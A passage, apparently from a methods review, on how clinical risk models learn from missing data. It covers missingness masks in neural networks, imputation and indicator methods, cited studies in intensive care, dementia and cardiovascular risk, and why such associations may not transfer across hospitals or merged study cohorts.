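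The difference appears when the model moves to a clinic where readings are one year old. The regression on held values still uses a coefficient of 0.25β, but the correct coefficient for these readings is 0.71β, so it underestimates the risk of patients with high readings. The regression on best guesses stays correct if the clinic shrinks each reading by the one-year correlation. The two models would have scored equally in a test on patients with the same four-year gaps.

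## What a model learns from the missingness mask

In the earlier blood pressure example, a reading from four years ago should get a quarter of the weight of a new one. A network can weight old and new readings differently only if its inputs distinguish them, and the missingness mask provides that information. The mask also records who had a measurement, which can predict the outcome for reasons that have little to do with the age of a reading.

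### How a mask enters a network

The simplest method adds one input for each variable, so a visit with a blood pressure and a biomarker has four inputs, two values and two mask entries. A linear model can do little with the extra inputs. If x is the filled-in value and m is the mask, the model's score is

w · x + θ · (1 − m).

In a linear model with a missingness indicator, a missing value adds a constant θ to the score, and an observed value has the same weight w whether it is a day or ten years old. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) point out in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* that if the pipeline fills gaps with zeros, this is equivalent to imputing the same value, θ/w, for every patient whose value is missing.

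A neural network can use the mask to change the weight on a reading. Suppose standardised blood pressure always lies between −3 and 3. One hidden unit computes max(0, x + 3), and another computes max(0, x + 3 − 10(1 − m)). For a measured value, both units give x + 3. For a held value, the second unit gives zero, because x + 3 never exceeds 6. If the network adds 0.25β times the first unit to 0.75β times the second, a measured value has a weight of β and a held value has a weight of 0.25β, which are the correct weights for fresh and four-year-old readings. A separate weight on the mask corrects for the difference in the leftover constants.

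Recurrent networks, which process a record one time step after another, can use gates to discount filled values. Lipton and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a memory and multiplies new information by an input gate between 0 and 1 before storing it. Suppose the gate is σ(−3 + 6m), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and m is 1 for a measured value and 0 for a filled one. The gate is then 0.95 for a measured value and 0.05 for a filled one, so the filled value barely changes the memory. If the time steps are equal, the network can also compute how old a held value is by counting consecutive gaps. GRU-D, which lets old values fade, also feeds the mask into its gates.

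One fault of carrying the last reading forward is that it makes people who stop attending look stable. The missingness mask corrects this by marking which readings were observed, so a network can treat repeated readings as evidence of stability and a carried-forward one as old information.

### Early evidence from intensive care

Lipton and colleagues tested masks on 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. They put 13 variables, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose, on an hourly grid and trained models to identify which of 128 diagnoses doctors had recorded for each child. The table gives the AUC averaged over the diagnoses.

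| Model | Zeros in gaps | Zeros and mask | Hold | Hold and mask | Mask only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.692 |
| Network without memory | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| LSTM | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.821 | 0.783 |

Adding the mask improved the LSTM's score by 0.012 when gaps were filled with zeros and by 0.014 when they were filled with the last measured value. Logistic regression hardly changed, as expected from the argument about linear models. An LSTM given only the mask still reached 0.783.

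Lipton and colleagues also report a pooled AUC, which rose from 0.866 to 0.873 with the mask. That figure is harder to interpret because it mixes common and rare diagnoses, so a model that gave every child the same list of average rates would score 0.713.

For acute respiratory failure, which affected about one child in ten, a model given only the missingness mask had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.841 for a model given only the measurements. For dialysis, the mask-only model had the higher AUC (0.904 against 0.855), but the test set included only about 25 children on dialysis. Doctors recorded the diagnoses during or after each stay, so they probably ordered some of the monitoring because of a diagnosis they had already made. The mask might therefore be much less useful for predicting future illness.

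Shung, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network predicts need for red blood cell transfusion*, found no benefit from the missingness mask in other hospitals. Their LSTM predicted whether intensive care patients with bleeding in the gut would receive a transfusion in the next four hours. They trained it on 2,032 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 1,526 admissions to 12 large American hospitals. In the test, adding the mask changed the AUC from 0.65 to 0.64 when missing values were filled with the mean, and from 0.66 to 0.65 when the last value was carried forward.

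The comparison between models with and without a mask is not quite clean, because Shung and colleagues had already replaced every laboratory test that was missing more than half the time with an indicator of whether staff had run it. The models "without" a mask therefore had part of one. The AUC fell to 0.81 in Boston, but the mask may not explain much of the drop, since about three-quarters of the Boston patients received a transfusion and only a third of the others did.

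### Doctors' habits, study design and drop-out

The zeros in a mask come from several sources, which leave different patterns in the table and carry different information.

Doctors' choices about which patients to test produce scattered zeros in the mask. Suppose a doctor orders the biomarker test for 300 of 1,000 patients because their symptoms are worrying, and 60 of them (20%) have the event. Of the 700 untested patients, 21 (3%) do. A network that receives only the mask can correctly predict a 20% risk for tested patients and 3% for untested ones. It has learned the doctor's judgement, including anything the doctor noticed but didn't record. If the clinic starts testing everyone, the network will predict 20% for all 1,000 patients, although only about 8% of them have the event.

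If a study was not designed to measure a variable, that column is empty for all its participants, healthy or ill. As the example of Study B showed, a network can use the resulting zeros to recognise the study and its event rate, but they don't distinguish healthier participants from sicker ones within the study.

When participants drop out, their rows are empty from that visit onwards. Suppose that 10% of people who attend the year 4 visit have an event later, compared with 25% of those who miss it, because some were too ill to travel. The zeros in the mask then carry information about health. But a clinic usually calculates a risk when the patient is present, so the record ends with a row of measurements, and the pattern that signalled a 25% risk in the study seldom occurs. Drop-out can also leak the outcome. If researchers give the network a full ten-year grid, every row after a participant's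 death is empty, and the network can infer the date of death from the mask. To prevent this, the input has to stop at the moment of prediction.

Like the four-year gap between visits, a zero can have more than one meaning. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a hospital patient's heart rate may be missing because the patient went for a walk or because of an emergency. A recurrent network can use the surrounding readings to separate these cases, but a linear model has to give every gap in that column the same weight.

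### Gaps that a network can find without a mask

Leaving out the mask does not remove this information, because filled values often look different from measured ones. Holding the last value forward creates exact repeats. Suppose each blood pressure reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, as before. Even if a person's true pressure stays the same, two readings match to the nearest whole number only about 6% of the time. If people skip 10% of visits, about two-thirds of exact repeats are held values. If two variables with this much error both repeat at the same visit, there is about a 97% chance that the person skipped it.

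Averages used to fill in missing values can be easy to recognise. If a laboratory reports the biomarker to one decimal place, a patient there with a value of 2.4837 must have a missing measurement.

Without a mask, the LSTM in Los Angeles did better with zeros in the gaps than with the last value carried forward, whereas the other two models did worse with zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had learned to recognise zeros as missing values, which was harder when values were carried forward. They conclude that it may be impossible to hide missingness completely from a powerful enough model.

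#### What theory says about constant filling

Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) proved in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that a model can learn to recognise a constant that replaces missing values. In one of their examples, a variable x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is x² plus random noise, and half the values of x are missing completely at random. The best prediction for someone whose x is missing is the average of x², or one-third.

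A model trained only on complete records learns the curve x². If researchers then fill in a new patient's missing x with the average, 0.5, the model predicts 0.25, which is too low because patients with missing x have an average outcome of one-third. If they also fill the gaps in the training data with 0.5, half of the training records have x = 0.5, and a flexible model learns a spike there, in effect treating 0.5 as "missing". It predicts about 0.24 at 0.49, one-third at 0.5 and about 0.26 at 0.51.

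Josse and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible predictions under several conditions:

- Values are missing at random, given other variables that are always measured.
- Training and new data have the same constant in the gaps.
- The learning method is universally consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it approaches the best possible predictions whatever the data look like.
- Measured values vary continuously, so that almost nobody truly has the constant as their value.

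Real measurements are rounded, so some people's values equal the constant used to fill gaps. Filling gaps with a number outside the possible range keeps them distinct from real measurements. Using the same constant consistently matters more in practice. If a hospital fills gaps with its own average of 0.52, the model treats 0.52 as a real measurement and predicts 0.27.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) removed the condition about why values are missing. Its proof covers any pattern of missing values in any number of variables, and almost every smooth rule for calculating a missing value from the person's other values. Suppose an analyst fills in missing biomarker values with 1 + 0.015 × blood pressure. On a graph of the two variables, people with filled-in values lie exactly on a line, while people with measured values scatter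 around it. A network that learns this line can therefore distinguish filled-in values from measured ones. With three variables, people missing one value lie on a surface and people missing two lie on a curve.

These proofs hold for unlimited data. Le Morvan and colleagues warn that the best prediction rule may contain abrupt jumps that take a very large sample to learn. The number of possible patterns of missing values also doubles with each incomplete variable. However, some patterns in a merged cohort are easy to learn because everyone in a study has the same one, as all 6,000 people in Study B do.

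### Random filling in a dementia risk score

Filling gaps at random avoids these regularities. Kavaklı and Tek (2026) used this method in *ITU-DESC* to build a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, which examined about half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 at 22 British centres between 2006 and 2010. Of the 500,410 participants they analysed, 11,380 (2.27%) developed dementia over a median of 16.6 years.

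The score is a set of decision trees, which can handle missing values without filling them in. When a tree splits people by blood pressure, it can send everyone without a reading to whichever side gives better predictions, or separate people with readings from those without. Josse and colleagues recommend this approach because it works whether or not the gaps are informative. Kavaklı and Tek avoided it because the trees can learn from the gaps, and they wanted predictors that would still work where staff collect data differently.

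Random hot-deck filling replaces each missing value with one drawn at random from all the recorded values of that variable in the training data. A missing blood pressure might become 118 or 163, whatever the person's age or weight. The filled values have the same distribution as the measured ones, so no particular value marks a gap.

Some gaps have a known meaning, which Kavaklı and Tek preserved. A missing age at death for a participant's mother usually means she is alive, so they gave living mothers a value below the possible range.

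#### What the gaps contained

Age was the only one of the score's 38 predictors with no missing values. Each of the other 37 was missing more often among people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, the link remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation, ethnicity, assessment centre and year of recruitment. The table groups participants by number of missing predictors and gives odds ratios adjusted for the same factors.

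| Missing predictors | Participants | Developed dementia | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 247,200 | 1.76% | 1 |
| 1 | 138,901 | 2.38% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 45,172 | 3.24% | 1.47 |
| 3 or 4 | 29,081 | 3.61% | 1.61 |
| 5 or more | 40,056 | 3.01% | 1.50 |

The largest difference was in a memory test that involved matching pairs, where the time for the second round was missing for 10.2% of future dementia cases and 3.8% of other participants. People who did not finish the test counted as missing, and some of them may already have had memory problems. The difference was much smaller for blood tests, such as the share of white cells that are neutrophils (6.1% against 5.0%). The availability of blood results depends more on how the centres handled samples. Most participants with five or more gaps had no blood results, which probably explains why their dementia rate was lower than that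 of people with three or four gaps.

#### What random filling achieved and cost

Kavaklı and Tek tested the ITU-DESC score on 50,041 participants held out from the start, and it had an AUC of 0.853. UKB-DRP, an earlier dementia model from the same study, had an AUC of 0.841 when gaps were filled with random values and 0.847 with its original handling of gaps, which closed about half the distance to ITU-DESC. The gain of 0.006 probably overstates what the pattern of gaps added, because the original handling also avoided the noise of random values.

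That noise weakens real effects. If a share q of a column is filled at random, then a share q of the people who appear to have any given value received it by chance. The event rate that a model sees at that value is

(1 − q) × (rate among people measured at that value) + q × (rate among people with a gap).

Once a column's missing values are filled in at random, no learning method can distinguish them from the measured values using that column alone. For example, 17.8% of participants had no result for APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Dementia developed in 10.1% of participants with two measured copies, 3.6% of those with one, 1.4% of those with none and 2.5% of those without a result. After random filling, the rates for two, one and no copies are 8.7%, 3.4% and 1.6%.

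If genotype were the only input, a person known to have two copies would receive a risk that is too low because of gaps in other people's records. A person without a genotype result would receive 1.6%, 3.4% or 8.7%, depending on the random draw. The other 37 predictors in the real score reduce both errors, but a patient's estimated risk still depends partly on chance. The choice of predictors also depended partly on chance. When Kavaklı and Tek repeated the selection with ten different sets of random draws, 120 predictors appeared in at least one list, but only 29 appeared in all ten. They kept those that appeared in eight or more.

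Random filling would do more harm in a merged cohort, where whole columns are empty. In the invented pool, 60% of people have no biomarker value, so a biomarker that affected disease would keep only about 40% of its apparent effect. If the biomarker has no effect, random filling removes the false contrast between 15% and 5%, but the model then predicts 9% for everyone, which is wrong for all three studies.

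Random filling may not hide the gaps completely either. Two liver enzymes in the score, ALT and AST, usually rise together, and participants missing one measurement are often missing the other. Independent draws will sometimes put a very high value beside a very low one, and a flexible model could learn that such pairs are usually filled in. Drawing from similar participants would avoid these pairs but would bring back some of the dependence on how staff collected the data. Kavaklı and Tek leave open whether any method can preserve the relations between variables and still hide the gaps.

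ITU-DESC is a tree model trained on data from one study with a common protocol, so its results may not carry over to neural networks or merged cohorts. Kavaklı and Tek also had no outside cohort in which to check whether the information they withheld from the model would have failed.

### Unequal access to tests

Gaps can also reflect which patients can get a test. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this happens. Patients with poor access to care have fewer tests and shorter histories. Guidelines based on research in one group may not recommend a useful test for another. Doctors may skip a test because they do not expect a disease in a certain group. The paper's evidence includes a study that found more gaps in the family histories of Black patients.

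A missingness mask marks every missing value with the same zero, whatever the reason it is missing. Suppose 4,000 patients have no biomarker result because their doctors saw no need for the test, and 3% of them have the event. Another 900 have no result because no nearby laboratory runs the test, and 10% of them have the event. A network that receives only the mask predicts a risk of 4.3% for all 4,900, which is less than half the true risk of the patients who could not get the test.

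To be fairer, analysts often fill gaps separately for each group, for instance with the group's own average. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that this can make the filled values less accurate for a disadvantaged group. Suppose only the sickest members of that group reach a hospital that runs the test, and their biomarker values average 4.0. The untested members average 2.5, about the same as everyone else. Filling by group gives the untested members 4.0, while filling with the overall average gives them roughly the right value. Filling by group would be better if the whole group had higher values, but analysts cannot tell from the recorded data which situation applies.

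Jeanselme and colleagues found that no method of filling in missing values consistently reduced the differences between groups, either in simulations or in MIMIC-III, an American intensive care database. Switching between two methods with similar overall performance could even reverse which group received the better predictions. They therefore recommend trying several methods and comparing the predictions for each group.

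## Should a model use missingness as a predictor?

Researchers disagree about whether a risk model should learn from gaps in its data. Lipton and colleagues gave their network the missingness mask, whereas Kavaklı and Tek filled gaps at random so that their dementia score could not use them. In their 2020 review, Sisk and colleagues found 36 articles on methods that let a prediction model use the observation process. Most of the articles (24) added missingness indicators or summaries such as the number of tests. They recommended that applied researchers consider such methods. Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons urged more care in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method* (2020).

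The case for using gaps has three premises:

- Information: whether staff recorded a value is related to the outcome, beyond what the recorded values show.
- Permission: a prediction model may use any association with the outcome, whatever its cause.
- Stability: the association will be the same where the model is used.

If all three are true and there is plenty of training data, a model with the mask should predict at least as well as one without it, because it can learn to ignore the extra input.

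### Whether gaps carry information

Missing values in routine care often carry information, as the Boston laboratory tests showed, but in the PIONeeR lung cancer study they had little relation to prognosis. Whether missingness is informative therefore depends on the dataset, and an analyst can check it there.

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two risks that a model could estimate, one that takes into account which predictors were observed and one that does not. In the earlier example of a doctor who tested 300 of 1,000 patients, an untested patient's risk is 3% if the model uses the absence of the test and 8% if it does not. Both are correct, but they estimate different risks. The two risks are equal when the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded values.

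### Whether a model may use any association

A prediction, unlike a causal estimate, only has to be accurate. Catoire and colleagues note that methods that give biased estimates of effects, including filling in missing values with a constant, can still give the best possible predictions. As far as accuracy is concerned, then, a model may use missingness as a predictor.

However, an accurate model is not always useful. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) warns that a model, such as one for detecting sepsis early, may only reflect a suspicion that a clinician has already acted on. In the example of 1,000 patients, a model that receives only the mask has an AUC of 0.74. The doctor who ordered the tests would learn nothing from it, because its ranking comes entirely from that doctor's own decision. The model could still help someone else, such as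 a colleague taking over the ward at night, but its AUC overstates what it adds to the first doctor's judgement.

### Whether the association lasts

Van Smeden and colleagues warn that a missingness indicator adds the assumption that values go missing for the same reasons when a model is developed, tested and used. This is doubtful for routine records, because doctors and hospitals differ in when they order tests, and their practices change as guidelines do.

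#### The curse of knowing

Using a model can also change the measurement habits its predictions depend on. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this the curse of knowing. Suppose general practitioners measure cholesterol mainly in patients they worry about. A model trained on their records will associate a missing cholesterol value with lower risk. Once the practitioners know this, they may start to measure cholesterol in other patients or for other reasons, and a missing value would then no longer indicate the same risk as it did in the training data.

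Groenwold simulated 20,000 people to illustrate the effect. Each had one predictor that doctors might measure and another that nobody recorded. Both raised the risk of the outcome, which occurred in about 34% of people. Doctors measured the first predictor in about half of the people, mostly those with high values of both. Groenwold fitted a logistic regression that included a missingness indicator, then applied it to 20,000 new people under four testing policies. The table compares this model with one that used multiple imputation and no indicator.

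| Testing of the new people | C-statistic, indicator | Average predicted minus true risk, in points | C-statistic, imputation | Average predicted minus true risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Everyone tested | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| A random half tested | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Nobody tested | 0.500 | −15.1 | – | – |

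While doctors' testing habits stayed the same, the model with the missingness indicator did better than a model trained and tested on complete data, which had a C-statistic of 0.663. The indicator helped because doctors' choices about whom to test also reflected the predictor that nobody recorded. When doctors tested everyone, the model treated all 20,000 people like those doctors used to worry about, so its predictions were 10 percentage points too high. When testing became random, the model still predicted a risk of about 20% for anyone without a result, and it ranked people little better than chance.

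Imputation looks much safer under random testing, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, and the design implies that it did so for the new people too, whose outcomes a clinic would not yet know.

The study also included a model trained only on people with a measured value, without a missingness indicator. Its predictions were also 10.4 points too high when doctors tested everyone. Both models had learned the risk at each value from the people doctors chose to test, so a model can depend on testing habits even without an indicator.

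Groenwold thinks the feedback depends partly on how visible the model's inputs are. If a records system flags high-risk patients automatically, staff may never learn that it uses missing tests, and their testing habits may change little. A printed score chart, however, shows everyone that a missing cholesterol value lowers the score. The results come from one artificial dataset, and Groenwold offers them as an illustration, not an estimate of the effect's size in practice.

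#### When indicators help and when they harm

Indicators can do harm even when doctors' habits have not changed, if the model's users must enter every value. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated 864 combinations of settings, each 200 times, with 5,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. One predictor was always present and the other was missing for between 10% and 75% of people. The outcome occurred in 10% of people. The table summarises the effect of adding an indicator.

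| What the gaps depended on in training | If gaps also occur in use | If every value is measured in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little difference | Little difference |
| The other predictor | Little difference | Corrected the average predicted risk |
| The missing value itself | Slight improvement with multiple imputation | Corrected the average predicted risk |
| The outcome | Better than a model with complete data | Average predicted risk too low |

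The last row covers cases where an unrecorded cause of the outcome also affects who gets measured, and there the indicator causes harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the event, and the value is missing for 60 of them and for 360 of the other 900. Among people with a measured value, 40 of 580 have the event, or 6.9%. A model with an indicator learns this lower risk for measured people. If a clinic then measures everyone, the average prediction is about 7%, but the true rate is 10%. The error is in the opposite direction from Groenwold's because high-risk people were more likely to be measured there.

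Most of the improvements were small. The simulations kept the reasons for missing values the same in training and use, so they show how missingness indicators behave when those reasons are stable. Whether the model's users may leave a value blank is a separate question.

#### Handling gaps the same way in development and use

The simulations also tested what happens when researchers fill in missing values one way in training and another way in use. When new patients had missing values, leaving the outcome out of the imputation at every stage worked best. Models trained on data imputed with the outcome were noticeably worse calibrated when new patients' values had to be imputed without it. When every new patient had complete data, multiple imputation with the outcome was best for training. Sisk and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether the finished model will accept missing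 values, and then validating it under the same conditions.

Developers do not always handle missing values the same way when they build a model and when it is validated or used. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of QRISK3, the current version of the cardiovascular model. It was developed using multiple imputation that included the outcome, but it fills in a new patient's missing values with an average for their age and sex. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of cardiovascular risk models for people with type 2 diabetes, found that only 7 of 13 studies with both development and external validation handled missing values the same way in both.

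A team can also decide this separately for each variable. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* treats an unrecorded diagnosis as the absence of the disease. It uses missingness indicators for tests such as cholesterol, where a missing result in the clinic may be informative, and multiple imputation for variables that should always be available when the model is used.

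#### A small gain in one Belgian hospital

In the catheter study by Gao and colleagues, which used real records, missingness indicators gave the highest average AUC, up to 0.782, but this was only 0.006 higher than with median filling. They also had the best overall accuracy on each of the days compared and took the least computing time. Adding indicators to the other methods improved all of them slightly and brought their results closer together. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.783.

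A gain this small would not make up for much instability, and there are reasons to expect some. The study's data come from 2012 and 2013, so its results do not reflect later changes in practice. If the hospital began requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a ticked box would no longer indicate that a nurse had noticed something. Practice has already changed for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and one of the model's 21 predictors. Staff rarely ordered it after 2017, so its value has mostly been missing since then. Regular updating can help, but Gao and colleagues advise developers to find out why the data changed before recalibrating.

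### Whether ignoring the gaps is safer

These warnings suggest leaving the observation process out of a model that will be used elsewhere. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that developers often do this without evidence that it helps, and they test whether it does.

The paper defines a clinical presence shift as a change in when staff measure patients or what they measure, while the patients and their underlying risks stay the same. Because the shift changes the recorded data, it also changes the best way to estimate risk from them.

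As a natural example, the study compared weekday and weekend admissions in MIMIC-III. It used 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later survival in 31,692 patients who had survived that period. The 6,827 weekend patients arrived between 8 pm on Friday and 8 pm on Sunday. Staff measured glucose an average of 3.3 times in the first day for weekday patients and 2.5 times for weekend patients. They measured sodium slightly more often for weekend patients.

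#### DeepJoint's three outputs

Jeanselme and colleagues' own network, DeepJoint, treats the observation process as something to predict as well as something to learn from. An LSTM receives the test results, the mask and the time since the previous tests, and updates its hidden state h after each set of tests. Three smaller networks then use h:

- A timing network estimates when the next set of tests will take place.
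- A missingness network estimates which of the 21 tests it will include.
- A survival network uses the last hidden state of the first day to estimate how a patient's hazard of death compares with the baseline.

The timing network gives the probability that staff run more tests within a time ε as

1 − exp(−I(h, ε)),

where I is a network that can only increase with ε, so the probability never falls as more time passes. Training minimises

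(1 − α) × survival error + α × (weighted errors of the other two networks),

with α set to 0.1 or 0.3. The extra outputs push the hidden state to describe how staff monitor the patient, and the survival network has to work from the same description.

A theorem from earlier work on networks with several tasks suggests why this might help. It concerns how much a small change in the input changes a network's error. If the network has M tasks and the correlation between any two tasks' responses to the change is ρ, the effect is proportional to

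√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

With three unrelated tasks this is 0.58, 42% lower than with a single task, and with perfectly correlated tasks it is 1, which is no reduction. The theorem holds only for extremely small changes, and Jeanselme and colleagues accept that medical settings are unlikely to differ so little.

#### Weekday models at the weekend

In the seven days after the first day, 8.5% of weekend patients died, compared with 6.5% of weekday patients, so a drop in performance at weekends could come from the patients and not from the model. The study therefore tested two versions of each model on the same weekend patients, one trained on weekday admissions and one on weekend admissions, with equal numbers of training patients. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between their C-indices. The table gives the results for deaths within seven days, with standard deviations in brackets.

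| Model | Information about the observation process | C-index at weekends, trained on weekdays | C-index at weekends, trained on weekends | Transfer loss, weekday to weekend | Transfer loss, weekend to weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | Mask and times, as inputs and outputs | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.014 (0.012) | 0.005 (0.003) |
| LSTM with indicators | Mask and times, as inputs | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.014 (0.005) |
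| Last results and counts | Number of tests | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.020 (0.013) | 0.010 (0.004) |
| GRU-D | Mask and decay over time | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.033 (0.015) | 0.003 (0.002) |
| LSTM without indicators | None | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.032 (0.017) | 0.019 (0.005) |
| LSTM on hourly averages | None | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.029 (0.015) | 0.005 (0.003) |
| Last results only | None | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.026 (0.012) | 0.009 (0.004) |

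The three models that ignored the observation process transferred worse to weekends. Their performance fell by 0.026 to 0.032, about twice as much as that of DeepJoint or the LSTM with indicators. One possible reason, suggested by Groenwold's synthetic data, is that leaving out the mask does not remove the effect of doctors' choices, because those choices also determine which values the model learns from.

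The evidence for DeepJoint itself is weaker. The standard deviations are about as large as the gaps between models. The loss is also an absolute difference, so random variation alone makes it positive. DeepJoint's two C-indices differ by only 0.001, yet its loss is 0.014, presumably because the study averaged the absolute differences over 100 resamplings of the test patients. The LSTM with indicators did better when trained on weekdays than on weekends, and the study counted that as a loss too.

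The ranking of the models also changes between comparisons. When models trained on weekend patients were tested on weekday patients, where the test set is larger and the results more precise, GRU-D lost the least performance, and the LSTM on hourly averages lost as little as DeepJoint. The LSTM with indicators lost 0.014, almost three times as much as the hourly LSTM without them. For deaths within 30 days, the LSTM without indicators had the highest C-index of the models trained on weekday patients and tested on weekend patients (0.639, against 0.636 for DeepJoint).

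A weekend in one hospital is also a mild shift. The laboratory, the records system and many of the staff are the same, and the study kept only tests that staff had run at least once in the first day. None of the 21 variables was completely missing, unlike Study B's biomarker. In Kim and colleagues' sensor benchmark, where the sampling pattern changed much more, networks that received a mask lost a large part of their accuracy. The weekend comparison also measured only ranking, not whether the predicted risks were at the right level. It is evidence against the common assumption that ignoring the observation process makes a model portable, but it does not support using missingness indicators everywhere.

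### Middle positions

Several methods try to keep the information in gaps while making the model less dependent on one pattern of testing.

#### A separate model for each combination

The pattern submodel method fits a separate model for each combination of recorded variables, using only the people with exactly that combination. A new patient's risk comes from the model for their combination. The available-cases method in the prostate study differs slightly because it also trains on people who have the new patient's variables plus others. In the invented pool, a person without a biomarker result would get a predicted risk of 9% from the available-cases method and 5% from a pattern submodel, which would use Study B alone.

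Fitting a separate submodel to each combination of recorded predictors needs no assumption about why values are missing, and Catoire and colleagues list it among the methods that can be optimal whatever the reason for the gaps. It still requires the reasons to stay the same between training and use, and it needs a lot of data. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) used ten markers of long-term stress on the body to predict hospital admission in 707 patients. The patients had 16 different combinations of recorded markers, the rarest found in a single patient. Since 117 patients were admitted, each submodel had about seven admissions on average.

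The submodels based on random forests had an AUC of 0.72 on the patients used to train them, the best of all the methods, but 0.60 on patients left out of training. Their calibration slope fell from 1.04 to −0.01. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks vary as much as they should, and a slope of 0 means that they are unrelated to outcomes. Simple logistic models that combined the markers into one score reached 0.60 to 0.61 on left-out patients with far fewer parameters.

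#### Survival models without imputation

Hong and colleagues try to keep the advantages of pattern submodels without dividing up the data. Their method, MissCVAE, uses two variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers that can be used to approximately rebuild it. One compresses the mask, and the other compresses the recorded values together with the compressed mask. A survival network then predicts risk from both lists. Similar patterns of gaps get similar lists, so the network can make reasonable predictions for patterns that were rare or absent in the training data.

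The simulations had 50,000 people and 15 variables with missing values, which allows 32,768 possible patterns of missingness. Hong and colleagues knew the true risks, so they could measure the squared error of each predicted risk curve.

| Method | Same gaps in training and testing | Test patterns absent from training | Different reasons for gaps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.171 |
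| MissCVAE | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.163 |
| Regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Average filling | 0.176 | 0.254 | 0.176 |

The indicators lost their advantage over regression imputation when the reasons for missing data changed, as expected from the stability premise. MissCVAE lost less and kept a lead of 0.003 over regression imputation, but its results varied by about 0.006 between simulations, so that lead could be chance. The performance of the two imputation methods hardly changed.

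The differences nearly disappeared in real English general-practice records. Hong and colleagues trained on patients in London and tested on patients in the North East. For predicting chronic kidney disease, every method that used the laboratory results had a C-index between 0.755 and 0.762. For predicting death, missingness indicators had a C-index of 0.706 and MissCVAE had 0.700. The two regions share a national health service, so their testing habits may not differ much.

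#### Learning values and gaps together

*Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* proposes another way to transfer a model between hospitals. One network learns from 8,267 MIMIC-III admissions how 13 laboratory values and their masks occur together, then generates artificial admissions with the same relations. A second network is trained to predict hidden values in the artificial admissions, then makes predictions for other hospitals without retraining.

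The network's typical error on hidden values from the eICU hospitals was 0.204 of each test's range, compared with 0.242 for a version that learned the values and the masks separately and 0.235 for one trained directly on the real admissions. The relation between a value and the decision to measure it seems to carry over to other hospitals to some extent, at least in American intensive care. But the network predicts laboratory values, not patient outcomes, and in the studies of ventilated children and catheter patients, filling in missing values more accurately hardly improved the predictions.

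### Which premise fails in a merged cohort

The real patients in these comparisons came from routine care, where a value is often missing because of a decision about the patient. In a merged research cohort, most values are missing because of a study's protocol, which affects the three premises differently.

Missingness appears to be informative in the pooled data, but mostly about which study a person joined. Its pooled association with the outcome can even be the reverse of the association within a study. Suppose that 200 people in Study A skip the biomarker test, some because they feel too ill, and that 60 of them (30%) have the event, compared with 340 (19%) of the other 1,800 people in the study. Everyone in Study C has the test and nobody in Study B does. The pooled figures are as follows.

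| Group | People without a biomarker value | Event rate | People with a biomarker value | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 200 | 30% | 1,800 | 19% |
| Study B | 6,000 | 5% | 0 | – |
| Study C | 0 | – | 2,000 | 10% |
| Whole pool | 6,200 | 6% | 3,800 | 14% |

In Study A, people with a missing value have a higher risk. Across the pooled data they have a lower one, because most missing values belong to Study B's healthy volunteers, who outnumber the people who skipped the test by 30 to 1. A model given only the missingness mask would predict a 6% risk for someone too ill to attend, a fifth of the true risk. A network could learn both patterns if other inputs, such as the visit schedule, identified the study, but its predictions at a new clinic would then depend on which study's schedule was closer to the clinic's.

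Nothing still forbids a model from using the study a person took part in to predict their risk, and the prediction would be accurate for another participant in the same study.

The stability premise fails once the model is used outside the studies. Doctors' testing habits may persist for years after a model is trained, which is why missingness indicators can work well in the hospital that supplied the data. But a study protocol applies only to that study's participants. A column left empty because Study B's designers omitted a test has no counterpart among new patients, so the association breaks even without feedback from doctors. The prostate study fits this account, since its missing-indicator model ranked the held-out hospital's patients best but overestimated their risks.

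Scattered gaps within a study may still be useful for prediction, because a participant who skips a test in Study A may resemble a patient who skips one at a clinic. An analyst could use these gaps by adding a missingness indicator only for variables that a person's study tried to collect. There would then be much less evidence than the size of the pool suggests. In this example, only 200 of the 10,000 people skipped the biomarker test, and the 95% confidence interval around their 30% event rate runs from about 24% to 36%.

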